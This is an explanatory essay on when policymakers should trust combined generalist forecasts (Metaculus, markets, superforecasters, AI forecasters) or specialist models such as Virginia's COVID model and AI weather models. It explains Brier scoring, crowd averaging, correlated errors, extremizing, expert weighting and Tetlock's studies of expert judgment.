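# When policy should rely on generalist forecasts and when on specialist models

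## Generalist and specialist forecasts, and how they are scored

Governments rely on forecasts for decisions such as how many hospital beds to staff and whether to evacuate a coast. They get these forecasts from two broad kinds of source. Forecasting tournaments and betting markets gather estimates from many people with no special training in the subject, and lately from AI systems too, and combine them into one number. This approach owes much to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began testing political experts' predictions in the 1980s. Universities, scientific agencies and insurers build a model of one thing, such as an epidemic or a hurricane, and run it forward. Weather services have worked this way since the 1950s. The two approaches often cover the same question, and they can disagree.

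In the summer of 2021, when Covid cases were low and the Delta variant had just arrived, Virginia's health department had both generalist and specialist forecasts. Suppose an official had to decide, in the second week of July, whether to keep contact tracers on for August. The department was running a tournament with Metaculus, a website where volunteers post forecasts and an algorithm combines them. One question, which juancambeiro (2021) posted as *In Virginia, what will be the 7-day moving average…*, was about the state's daily new cases on 1 August. Forty-six people answered, and their combined forecast stood at 194. The department also contracted epidemic modellers at the University of Virginia. On 9 July the UVA Biocomplexity Institute's *UVA COVID-19 Model Weekly Update* (2021) warned that with Delta the state could reach a sustained peak of 6 daily cases per 100,000 people, beginning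 in August, or about 500 a day in a state of some 8.6 million.

The actual figure on 1 August was 1,245, more than six times the crowd's forecast and over twice the modellers' projected peak. An official who relied on either would have had too few tracers, though the shortage would have been smaller with the model.

The crowd's number was also a best guess at what would happen, while the modellers' number was what would follow from stated assumptions. On the current course, the modellers expected only a "small bump". Three weeks earlier, the June issue of the same *UVA COVID-19 Model Weekly Update* (2021) had led with a scenario in which Virginians relaxed their precautions, which gave a peak of 8 per 100,000 in late July. The institute's slides from that month, *Estimation of COVID-19 Impact in Virginia* (2021), open by calling precise projection of cases "impossible and unnecessary". That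 is a fair view for a modeller, but it leaves the official to decide which scenario to believe.

The Virginia Department of Health used the university's scenarios and Metaculus forecasts for different purposes. According to its report *Modeling and Foresight during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022), officials paused building field hospitals in 2020 based on the scenarios, and in spring 2021 they used the Metaculus forecasts to anticipate how many virus samples the federal government would want for sequencing.

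### Who forecasts, and whether anyone combines the forecasts

"Crowd against model" runs together two questions, who is forecasting and whether anyone has combined the forecasts.

Generalist aggregation combines forecasts from many people or AI systems that are not specialists in the question's field. The figure of 194 came from this method. Some of the 46 forecasters may have known a good deal about viruses, but the platform did not require it.

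A specialist model is a mechanistic or statistical model for one field. The University of Virginia's COVID-19 model is mostly mechanistic. It divides each county's population into susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered people and moves them between groups at rates that the modellers tune until the output matches the county's recorded cases. They then run the model forward, changing a rate to create a scenario. For Delta, they made the virus 60% more transmissible than the variant before it. A statistical model is fitted to patterns in past numbers without simulating infections.

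A domain expert is a person with professional knowledge of the field, whether or not they forecast well. For example, Danny Avula, Virginia's vaccine coordinator, told a press briefing to expect a Delta surge in late summer or early fall, as WTVR's *Delta variant will lead to virus surge in unvaccinated Virginia communities* reported.

| | One forecast, uncombined | Many forecasts, combined |
|---|---|---|
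| **Generalists** | A single Metaculus user's answer to the Virginia question | The Metaculus community forecast of 194 cases a day |
| **Specialists** | The University of Washington's IHME model in April 2020 (a peak of 2,854 Virginians in hospital) | The ensemble of disease models at the ForecastHub of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) |

The bottom right cell, which people often forget, contains ensembles of specialist models. An ensemble combines several models' forecasts into one. The CDC's short-term ensemble has drawn on more than 40 models, and the University of Virginia runs a smaller one that combines its epidemic model with autoregressive statistics, a neural network and a filtering method from engineering. Every member of these ensembles is a specialist that uses disease data to forecast disease numbers, and none could give a probability for a ceasefire.

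Comparing diagonally across the table makes it hard to tell why one group forecast better. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, writes that Tetlock's 2005 book found subject specialists "barely more predictive than dart-throwing chimps". Those specialists were forecasting individually. If a combined crowd later beats single experts like them, the reason may be the crowd's general outlook or the combining itself, which reduces error because individual mistakes partly cancel.

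Single models can also differ widely. On 7 April 2020, Virginia's policymakers saw an IHME forecast that hospitalizations would peak at 2,854 and a forecast from the University of Pennsylvania's CHIME model that they would peak a month later at 38,590, thirteen times as high. If a crowd had competed against only one of these models, the result would have depended mostly on which one the organisers picked.

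*Utility of human judgment ensembles during times of pandemic uncertainty* (Venkatramanan, Cambeiro and colleagues, 2022) provides a fairer test, comparing the combined Metaculus forecast with the CDC's combined models during the first Omicron wave. The crowd consisted of 129 people who made 8,355 predictions on 60 questions. For case numbers up to four weeks ahead, the two had similar errors, with the crowd slightly more accurate within two weeks, and both underestimated the surge. The paper's authors came from Metaculus, the university and the health department, so both sides were represented. The two forecasts may not have been fully independent, because the department posted the university's slides publicly every Friday and Metaculus forecasters could read them. If they did, the crowd's forecast was partly an average of the specialists' forecasts.

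### Where AI belongs

AI appears in both rows. A language model that will give a probability for an election, a war or an interest rate is a generalist, however much it has read about each. The term "AI forecaster" usually means such a model with a search tool and several sampled answers, which puts it in the combined column. According to Harford, the best of these systems now score 68.8 on the index of ForecastBench, an ongoing test, against 68.9 for superforecasters. He calls them "specialised", but they specialise in forecasting rather than in any one field, so they stay in the top row.

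An AI weather model is a specialist, trained on weather data to predict weather. According to Google DeepMind (2026), its model's three-day cyclone forecasts are about as accurate as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. By September 2026 it had the most accurate storm tracks of the season, ahead of the National Hurricane Center's official ones, as Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported. When Hurricane Isaias formed that October, conventional models first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed from the start to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). One storm proves little, and the season's record is stronger evidence, but neither shows whether a language model can forecast a coup.

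Weather forecasters use the word "ensemble" differently. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) describes a weather ensemble as usually one model run many times from slightly different starting conditions, to see how far the results spread. DeepMind's newest hurricane ensemble has 64 members, all from the same system. Such runs share any flaws in that system, so they count as one specialist in the table.

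### Polls, markets, superforecasters and base rates

A prediction poll, such as Metaculus, collects stated probabilities and combines them by formula. If one participant answers 40% and another 10%, the plain average is 25%, though most platforms refine this, for example by giving more weight to recent forecasts or to people with good records.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 if the Republican candidate wins and trades at 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a market or a poll and had them forecast 261 geopolitical events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. Polls of people working in teams beat the market, but only after the researchers discounted old forecasts,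 weighted people by past performance and recalibrated the result. A crowd's forecast therefore depends a good deal on the formula used to combine individual forecasts.

A superforecaster is a generalist selected for an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, earned on questions across many subjects. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Each season, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters into teams of their own. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Crowd Prediction Systems* that these small elite crowds beat ordinary crowds three times their size, and that it made little difference whether they used a poll or a market.

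A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. If 30 of the last 100 October days were wet, the base rate of rain in October is 30%, and a forecaster with no other information should forecast a 30% chance of rain. The hard part is choosing which past cases to count. October days that follow a wet day have a different base rate of rain from October days in general, and for something that has never happened, it may be unclear which past cases are relevant.

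### The Brier score and calibration

The usual way to grade a probability is the Brier score. Take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, square it, and average over all the questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and wrong scores 1. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) adds the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score and gives a scale from 0 to 2. Atanasov and colleagues still use that scale, so it is worth checking which one a study uses.

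Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not expect to improve by reporting a probability they didn't believe. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% and says so has an expected score of 0.21. Claiming that rain is certain would worsen the expected score to 0.30.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the days given a 70% chance of rain, about 70% should be wet. Calibration is desirable, but it is a poor test of knowledge. Suppose five of ten health districts will see a surge in cases. Ann gives every district a 50% chance. Ben gives five districts 80% and the other five 20%, and surges hit four of the first group and one of the second. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. But an official with enough spare staff for five districts can use Ben's forecast to reach four of the five surges, while Ann's gives no reason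 to prefer any district to another.

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) expresses the Brier score as the sum of calibration error and refinement. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the event then happened. Refinement measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases given the same probability. In the table below, Cara sorts the districts exactly as Ben does, but her probabilities of 95% and 5% are too extreme.

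| Forecaster | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (50% everywhere) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben (80% or 20%) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Cara (95% or 5%) | 0.0225 | 0.16 | 0.1825 |

Cara is badly calibrated but still more useful than Ann. Anyone who knows Cara's track record can read her "95%" as 80% and recover Ben's forecast, but no such adjustment to Ann's forecasts would distinguish one district from another. Foster and Hart also cite a 1998 result by Foster and Rakesh Vohra, that a simple procedure can produce calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does, without any knowledge of weather. Calibration still matters to an official who acts at a fixed threshold. If the rule is to send staff wherever the chance exceeds 90%, Cara's 95% forecasts will trigger it where the chance is only 80%.

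Scores from different sets of questions can't be compared directly because some questions are easier. Harford's example is that whether Scotland will be independent by the end of the month is easier to forecast than whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. The Brier score also requires a yes-or-no outcome, so for quantities such as case counts, Venkatramanan and colleagues used the percentage error and counted how often the true value fell inside the middle half of the crowd's range. For a calibrated crowd, that should happen half the time. For vaccine uptake it happened nearly 70% of the time, which Venkatramanan and colleagues present as a strength, though it also means the crowd was less sure than it could have been.

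### Two simple baselines

A score means little without a simple baseline to compare it with. For Brier's ten rain forecasts, stating the base rate every time would have scored 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale, against the forecasters' 0.095. For quantities that change over time, the two standard baselines are "no change", which repeats the latest value, and trend extrapolation, which continues the recent slope. Venkatramanan and colleagues extrapolated vaccine uptake by fitting a straight line to the last three, five or seven days, and the crowd usually beat this baseline at longer horizons.

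In the week ending 27 June, Virginia averaged about 2 daily cases per 100,000 people, or roughly 170 in total. A baseline forecast of no change would therefore have been about 170 for 1 August. The crowd forecast 194, which is so close, given the rounding, that an official could have made nearly the same forecast by assuming no change.

Trend extrapolation would have done worse. The UVA Biocomplexity Institute's mid-June slides show the case rate falling from 2.4 to 1.6 per 100,000 in a week. A straight line through those points reaches zero within two weeks. Repeating the same proportional fall each week gives about ten cases a day by 1 August, when the state actually had 1,245.

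Both baselines use only total cases, and in mid-June Delta was still too small a share of the total to reverse the fall in cases. The institute estimated that Delta made up 5% of Virginia's cases on 23 May and would reach half on 4 July. Because the modellers tracked the variant separately, they were able to project a late-summer wave, as one scenario among several, while total cases were still falling. They got the direction right but greatly underestimated the size. A forecast of "no change" is hard to beat in the long stretches when little happens, so a forecaster can earn a good average score in those periods and still miss the one turn an official needed to know about.

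## Why combining many forecasts works, and when it fails

The Metaculus forecast for Virginia combined predictions from 46 people, but it was less than a sixth of the true figure. Averaging reduces errors that differ between forecasters, but not errors they all share. A short calculation shows how much a crowd gains in each case, and when a single specialist will do better.

### The diversity identity

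Suppose three people forecast how many hospital beds a county will need next week. They answer 40, 55 and 70, and the county needs 50. The average forecast is 55, which is off by 5, so its squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, which average 175. The average forecast's squared error is 150 lower, which is exactly the spread of the forecasts, meaning their average squared distance from 55 (the average of 225, 0 and 225).

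The match holds for any set of numbers:

(crowd − outcome)² = average of (forecast − outcome)² − average of (forecast − crowd)²

An averaged forecast never has a larger squared error than its contributors have on average. Each person's error is the difference between their forecast and the crowd's average, plus the difference between that average and the outcome. Squaring this sum gives the square of each difference plus twice their product. The products cancel when averaged over everybody, because forecasts above the crowd's average balance those below it. The average individual squared error therefore equals the crowd's squared error plus the spread of the forecasts, which is their average squared difference from the crowd's average. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the full proof, which also covers weighted averages. *Diversity is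 the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the identity to yes-or-no questions, where the squared error is the Brier score.

That guarantee only compares the crowd with its average member, and the person who answered 55 did exactly as well as the crowd. More disagreement doesn't necessarily make the crowd more accurate. If a fourth person answers 150, the spread rises from 150 to about 1,805, but the average squared error rises more, from 175 to about 2,631, so the crowd misses by about 29 beds instead of 5.

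Averaging forecasts helps most when they fall on both sides of the truth, which researchers call bracketing. Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes how Jack Soll of Duke University asks students what value of nickels would fit in a 1.5-litre water bottle. Their guesses range from $20 to $2,000 but average $70, close to the correct $69. One student picked at random misses by $45 on average, a pair by $35 and a trio by $30. But if three forecasters predict 60, 65 and 70 beds and the true number is 50, all three are too high, and their average misses by 15, the same as their average individual miss.

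### Errors that forecasters share

Let each forecaster's error have a typical size σ (its standard deviation), and let any two forecasters' errors have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of n forecasts then has error variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The variance of the sum of n errors has n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of forecasters. Dividing by n² gives the formula for the variance of the average error. If the forecasters also share a constant bias b, the expected squared error rises by b². *AgenticRS-EnsNAS* (2026) uses a rearranged version of the same formula for ensembles of machine-learning models.

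If 25 generalists each have a typical error of 10 and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of their average is 13.6 and its typical error is about 3.7. Their average is then more accurate than a specialist model with a typical error of 6. At a correlation of 0.4, the variance rises to 42.4 and the typical error to about 6.5, so the specialist model is more accurate. The two are equally accurate at a correlation of one third.

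| Number of forecasters | Typical error at ρ = 0 | At ρ = 0.1 | At ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.2 | 6.3 |

The crowd in the last column would still lose with more forecasters, because adding people shrinks only the (1 − ρ)/n part of the formula. The rest of the error comes from what the forecasters have in common, such as the same news report or out-of-date case count, and averaging doesn't reduce it. At a correlation of 0.4, the average of 25 forecasters is about as accurate as the average of 2.4 independent ones, and a million forecasters would raise that only to 2.5. A shared bias does similar damage. If the errors are only weakly correlated, at 0.1, but everyone also leans 5 too low, the crowd's typical error is 6.2 and it loses again. An official couldn't detect these problems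 from the forecasts alone, because people who make the same mistake tend to agree.

Measured correlations are closer to the bad case than the good one, at least among experts. The Delft mathematician Roger Cooke has gathered forecasts from panels of specialists on questions whose answers later became known. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) found an average correlation of 0.39 between experts across 40 panels, measured by where the true value fell within each expert's stated range of possibilities.

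Olsson and Loveday (2015), in *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods*, studied economists who forecast growth, inflation and unemployment for central bank surveys in the US and the euro area. The squared error of the panel's combined forecast averaged 79% of the average individual's. With about 40 people on a typical panel, that implies a correlation of nearly 0.8 between forecasters' errors, if correlation is the only reason averaging didn't reduce the error further. Economists share much of their data and training, and a recession that none of them expects causes errors in all their forecasts at once. Both studies combined forecasts from domain experts, so neither shows how strongly generalists' errors are correlated. People from many backgrounds might make more varied mistakes, unless they all rely on the same news sources.

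A crowd's average forecast can still be more accurate than one member's forecast when the members' errors are correlated. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) compares a weighted average of the crowd's forecasts with the forecast of a member chosen by any rule fixed in advance, including rules that favour skill. The average was almost always more accurate, even when members shared a bias, unless the rule could pick the best member with certainty. The paper also re-analyses an experiment in which researchers deliberately gave sports bettors misleading information. The crowd's predictions were poor but still better than the individuals'. These results do not show whether a crowd would beat an outside specialist whose error is known to be smaller, though the specialist's forecast can also be included in the average.

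The same analysis shows that the best person to add to a crowd is often the one whose mistakes differ most from those of its members. Suppose two forecasters have typical errors of 10 and a correlation of 0.4. Adding a third with the same typical error and the same correlation with each of them would bring the crowd's error down to 7.7. Adding someone with a typical error of 14, but whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, would bring it down to 7.3. Making different mistakes is a stricter test than giving different answers, and *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) also uses it to define diversity among AI models.

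### Extremizing

Averaging has another weakness when the forecasts are probabilities. Suppose four forecasters are asked whether a government will fall by March, and each starts at 50%. Each then finds one piece of evidence, independent of what the others found, and moves to 70%. Their average is 70%.

Suppose four forecasters each start at 50%, see one independent piece of evidence, and move to 70%. A probability of 70% is odds of 7 to 3, so each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 7/3, or about 2.33. Someone who had seen all four pieces would multiply by 2.33 four times and reach odds of about 30 to 1, or 97%. If all four forecasters had read the same article, there would be only one piece of evidence and 70% would be right. If two had read one article and two had read another, the answer would be 84%. The forecasts are the same in all three cases, so the person combining them has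 to know which forecasters used the same evidence.

Extremizing means pushing the combined probability towards 0 or 1 to make up for this. A common formula raises the odds to a power. A power of 1 changes nothing, and a power of 4 turns 70% into 97%. Tournament organisers can choose the power that would have worked best on past questions.

The formula pushes forecasts away from 50%, though, rather than away from the probability forecasters held before seeing their evidence. Suppose governments of this kind fall in only 10% of comparable periods, and four forecasters with independent evidence each move from 10% up to 30%. Their combined evidence justifies a forecast of about 96%. The formula with a power of 4 would instead cut the forecast to 3%, because 30% is below 50%.

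*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) treats each forecaster as holding part of a common stock of information. It uses the overlap between the parts to decide how far to extremize the average probability, which means moving it closer to 0 or 1. Extremizing generally improved the averages of ordinary forecasters, but teams of superforecasters needed little or none because the members had already shared what they knew. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that the resulting method beat other model-based ways of combining probabilities in tests on real one-time events. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) reports that forecasts from very different sources need heavy extremizing.

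Extremizing a combined forecast too much hurts accuracy as much as extremizing it too little. Stating 97% when the evidence supports 70% worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.07, and so does stating 70% when the evidence supports 97%. An extremizing exponent that worked well on past questions can therefore make the forecast worse on a question where all the forecasters rely on the same leaked document.

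### Weighting forecasters by their record

If some forecasters are better than others, counting them equally seems wasteful. In 1969 the economists Bates and Granger proposed weighting each forecaster in inverse proportion to past squared error. Two forecasters with typical errors of 6 and 10 would get weights of 74% and 26%. If their errors are unrelated, the weighted average has a typical error of 5.1, against 5.8 for the plain average.

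The gain from using ideal weights instead of equal ones shrinks fast as the forecasters become more similar in accuracy. With typical errors of 9 and 10, ideal weights reduce the combined error only from 6.73 to 6.69. Nobody knows the ideal weights, and if two equally good forecasters have each answered eight questions, luck alone will make one of them look at least twice as good, by squared error, about one time in three. If both have a typical error of 10, weighting them two to one would then raise the combined error from 7.1 to 7.5.

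More elaborate weights also account for the correlations between forecasters, but a crowd of 25 has 300 of these correlations to estimate. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of work, describes large comparisons in which methods that ignored the correlations did better than methods that used them.

Economists call the strong performance of the plain average the forecast combination puzzle. Smith and Wallis gave the standard explanation in 2009, summarised in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), that when the ideal weights are close to equal, the error from estimating them outweighs the benefit. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two sets of weights must be very different to produce a detectable difference in accuracy. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) found that,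 for forecasts from professional economists, the plain average generally beat weights based only on past record, though a method that combined past record with the current forecasts performed well against both.

The puzzle mostly concerns forecasters of similar skill. Skill varies more in an open crowd, so weighting can help more. Budescu and Chen, in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied 1,233 people who forecast almost 200 current events. They scored each person by how much worse the crowd would have done without them, dropped everyone who made the crowd worse and weighted the rest by contribution. This method beat both the plain average and an average weighted by each person's own accuracy.

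Olsson and Loveday tried the same method on their economists, using only the previous quarter to judge who contributed. Most of the benefit came from choosing whom to leave out. Weighting the positive contributors equally gave a squared error 11% below the whole panel's, while also weighting them by contribution lowered it by only 4%, with very erratic results.

### Small selected crowds

In their 2014 paper *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick recommend ranking forecasters by past accuracy and averaging the top five equally. They tested this rule on 90 existing data sets and in simulations. When they ranked the economists in the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's survey by accuracy over the previous five quarters, the average forecast of the top ten was more accurate than that of the whole panel, and adding more people made it worse.

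The correlation formula shows why so few forecasters can be enough. At a correlation of 0.4, going from 5 forecasters to 25 reduces the typical error of their average only from 7.2 to 6.5. If choosing five people with good records yields typical individual errors of 8 instead of 10, their average has a typical error of 5.8 at the same correlation. That beats both the crowd of 25 and the specialist in the example above.

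Tisdall (2026) explains in *Consensus* that, in the simulations, the whole crowd outperformed both a small selected crowd and the best individual when its members had similar skill and their errors often bracketed the truth. The best individual did best when skill varied widely and everyone tended to err in the same direction. The small selected crowd was seldom far behind either, which matters to an official who can't tell which situation applies.

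Olsson and Loveday's test gives the idea moderate support. Small crowds chosen by ranking forecasters on the last four quarters had squared errors 16% below the whole panel's and beat it in 87% of trials. Ranking on the entire available record brought no improvement, although a longer record always helped in the simulations, possibly because simulated forecasters have fixed skill and real economists may not. Their procedure, which starts with the whole panel and removes one person at a time as long as the past error keeps falling, did best, with a squared error 26% below the whole panel's. That figure probably overstates the improvement, because they chose a one-quarter record after seeing that it gave the best results.

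Outside economics, Atanasov and colleagues found prediction markets and prediction polls equally good at identifying elite forecasters for such crowds. With either method, an organiser needs enough resolved questions to rank people, and many policy questions have no such record.

### Cooke's classical model

Cooke's classical model, which dates from the late 1980s, makes up for the missing track record by testing the experts. An analyst asks each domain expert to estimate the quantities the government cares about, along with test quantities whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. A typical panel has 11 experts and 14 test questions. For every quantity, each expert gives a median estimate and a 90% range, with a 5% chance that the true value falls below it and a 5% chance that it falls above.

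The analyst then scores each expert on calibration and informativeness, the terms used in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020). Calibration is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were correct would do at least this badly by chance. Informativeness is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff.

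Suppose Dana and Evan each answer ten test questions. Nine of the true values fall inside Dana's ranges, four below the middle estimate and five above it, and the tenth falls below the range. Dana's calibration score is 0.68. Only four true values fall inside Evan's ranges, with three above and three below, so Evan scores 0.002. Evan's ranges may be much narrower than Dana's, which would raise Evan's weight, but probably not by enough to offset a calibration score more than 300 times lower. Evan's opinion will therefore get almost no weight, regardless of reputation.

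The early evidence for weighting experts by their performance was weak. Cooke and Goossens found that this method beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that they scored the results with the same questions and formula used to set the weights.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared performance-weighted panels with equally weighted ones in 49 studies covering 530 experts. They set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions, scored the panels on the rest, and repeated this for different splits. The performance-weighted panels did better in 42 of the 49 studies. Most of their advantage came from narrower ranges, and they were slightly less well calibrated. The advantage was large where the best expert was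 well calibrated and small elsewhere.

They also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times and compared the shuffled panels with the real one. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average calibration should have landed in the top 5% of shuffles in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. About three quarters of the experts gave ranges too inaccurate to pass a standard statistical test. That helps to reconcile these results with the forecast combination puzzle, since weighting experts can improve on equal averaging by much more when most of the panel is badly calibrated. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports the same pattern in a test on language models, where equal averaging did well while every model was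 strong and became fragile once noisy ones joined.

Much of the improvement in the experts' point forecasts came from a simpler change, combining their probability distributions before taking a single number. In a study for the CDC, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their median estimates was 533, because a few very high guesses pulled it up. Averaging the experts' full distributions and taking the median of the result gave a figure close to 200.

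Across all the studies, errors from averaging experts' middle estimates were typically 1.46 times as large as errors from combining their distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as errors from combining them with the classical model's weights. The weights therefore accounted for a further improvement of only about 13%. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) attributes the larger errors from averaging middle estimates to extreme outliers, which are so frequent that the average may never stabilize, however many experts are added. This problem affects forecasts of quantities such as case counts or storm damage, which can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, but not forecasts of probabilities, which can't miss by more than 1.

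Weighting experts by their answers to test questions requires an analyst who understands the statistics, interviews with each expert, and good test questions, which are hard to write. The weights can also change greatly with the choice of questions. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, the weights were calculated from different sets of 13 questions. Only eight experts ever received any weight, and seven of them received all of it with some sets and none with others.

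Colson and Cooke acknowledge in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that experts' judgments can rarely be tested on the quantities of interest themselves. The shuffling result shows that an expert who does well on some test questions tends to do well on others from the same session. It will be decades before anyone can check whether the same expert is also the best guide to how far melting ice will raise the sea.

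## One-off political events

Cooke's classical model needs test questions that resemble the real one, and these are seldom available in politics. Robert Mugabe, for example, could lose power in Zimbabwe only once. Mill and Keynes doubted that such an event has a probability at all. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note the opposing view that every event is unique in some way, and that whether it has precedents depends on how one groups it with other events. Mugabe's fall can be grouped with those of many other long-serving rulers.

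Generalist forecasts should do best on one-off political events, because theory gives little guidance, much of the evidence is scattered across news reports and speeches, and a statistical model has few past cases to learn from. People who think generalists do better here usually cite Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, and a later claim that amateurs beat intelligence analysts by 30%, but neither is quite the comparison it seems.

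### Tetlock's twenty-year study

Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people whose work involved political or economic prediction, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists (Cato Unbound, *About this Issue*). They averaged more than 12 years in their specialties and gave 82,361 probabilities over two decades, according to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, count about 29,000 predictions, presumably because a typical question had three possible answers, each with its own probability.

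Experts forecast, for example, whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts barely beat a "chimp" that gave each answer a probability of one third. Simple rules that projected the recent past forward beat the experts, and a more elaborate statistical model beat them by a wide margin. Experts did no better inside their own field than outside it.

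Tetlock called experts working outside their field "dilettantes", and the word has misled people. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) is a review, written for the research consultancy Arb, of the studies comparing forecasters with experts. One of its authors had remembered Tetlock's book as showing that top generalists match experts. When they checked, they found that the dilettantes had doctorates too, and that Tetlock defines the word only in the last appendix.

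The book's one major test of lay people used psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, who did far worse than the experts and worse than the chimp. This result is in some tension with Tetlock's claim, quoted in The Scholar's Stage's *The Limits of Expertise*, that leading scholars are probably no better at reading events than journalists or "attentive readers of the New York Times". The undergraduates may not have been attentive readers, but they are the only amateurs in the comparison.

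Tetlock's choice of questions also narrowed the gap between experts and random guessing. In Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, the economist Bryan Caplan complains that Tetlock left out the "dumb questions", which experts would have answered far better than chance. On Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better, giving equal odds to each answer scores 0.67 on every three-way question. An expert asked whether US prices will halve, rise a hundredfold or do neither next year would score almost 0. Leaving out questions like this makes experts look closer to chance.

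Tetlock and colleagues add that the study was not designed to bring out the experts' best. It included no public contest, and Tetlock had to promise wary professionals anonymity. As Collins says, many probably answered off the top of their heads, but that doesn't explain why they did no better in their own fields than outside them.

Averaging improved these experts' forecasts too. Tetlock sorted the experts into "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds readily, and "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. Individual foxes were more accurate than individual hedgehogs, but the averages of the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes. The hedgehogs' extreme mistakes pointed in different directions and largely cancelled out. An official with a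 panel of opinionated specialists should therefore average their forecasts before dismissing them.

Foxes did have a weakness with detailed scenarios, which matters for anyone who commissions them. Around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, Tetlock asked experts for the chance that Canada would break up, and then asked again with the possibilities split into detailed scenarios. The probabilities for these scenarios should have summed to 1, but they summed to 1.58 on average and to 2.09 for the foxes, who could find something plausible in every scenario. Scaling the probabilities back to a total of 1 did not restore the foxes' accuracy, which fell to the hedgehogs' level.

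Gardner and Tetlock concede in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that the study didn't test how well experts forecast the consequences of a particular decision.

### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, sought the best achievable forecasts rather than typical ones in its Aggregative Contingent Estimation tournament. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* explains that the tournament aimed to produce accurate forecasting systems built from many people's judgments. Five research teams competed, alongside a control group. Kokotajlo (2019) reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that the questions had uncertain answers and were mostly about events between a month and a year away. In the first two years the teams answered more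 than 200 questions, on subjects such as oil prices, clashes between China and Japan, and who would be running Russia.

The Good Judgment Project, led by Mellers and Tetlock, won the forecasting tournament. According to Tetlock and colleagues, its best method beat the simple average of the project's own control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. Because the project randomly assigned its volunteers to different conditions, it could estimate where the accuracy came from. Better recruitment, training against common biases, and working in teams or markets each added roughly 10%. Better formulas for combining the forecasts added 35% over a plain average. These figures have different baselines, so they can't simply be added, but the formulas improved accuracy more than any single change to how forecasters were recruited, trained or organized.

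The most accurate formula in the third year was a generalist method called "All Surveys Logit". It combined the latest forecasts from some participants in the project's prediction polls, giving more weight to those with better records, more expertise and more promising psychological test results. It then moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%, by an amount tuned for accuracy.

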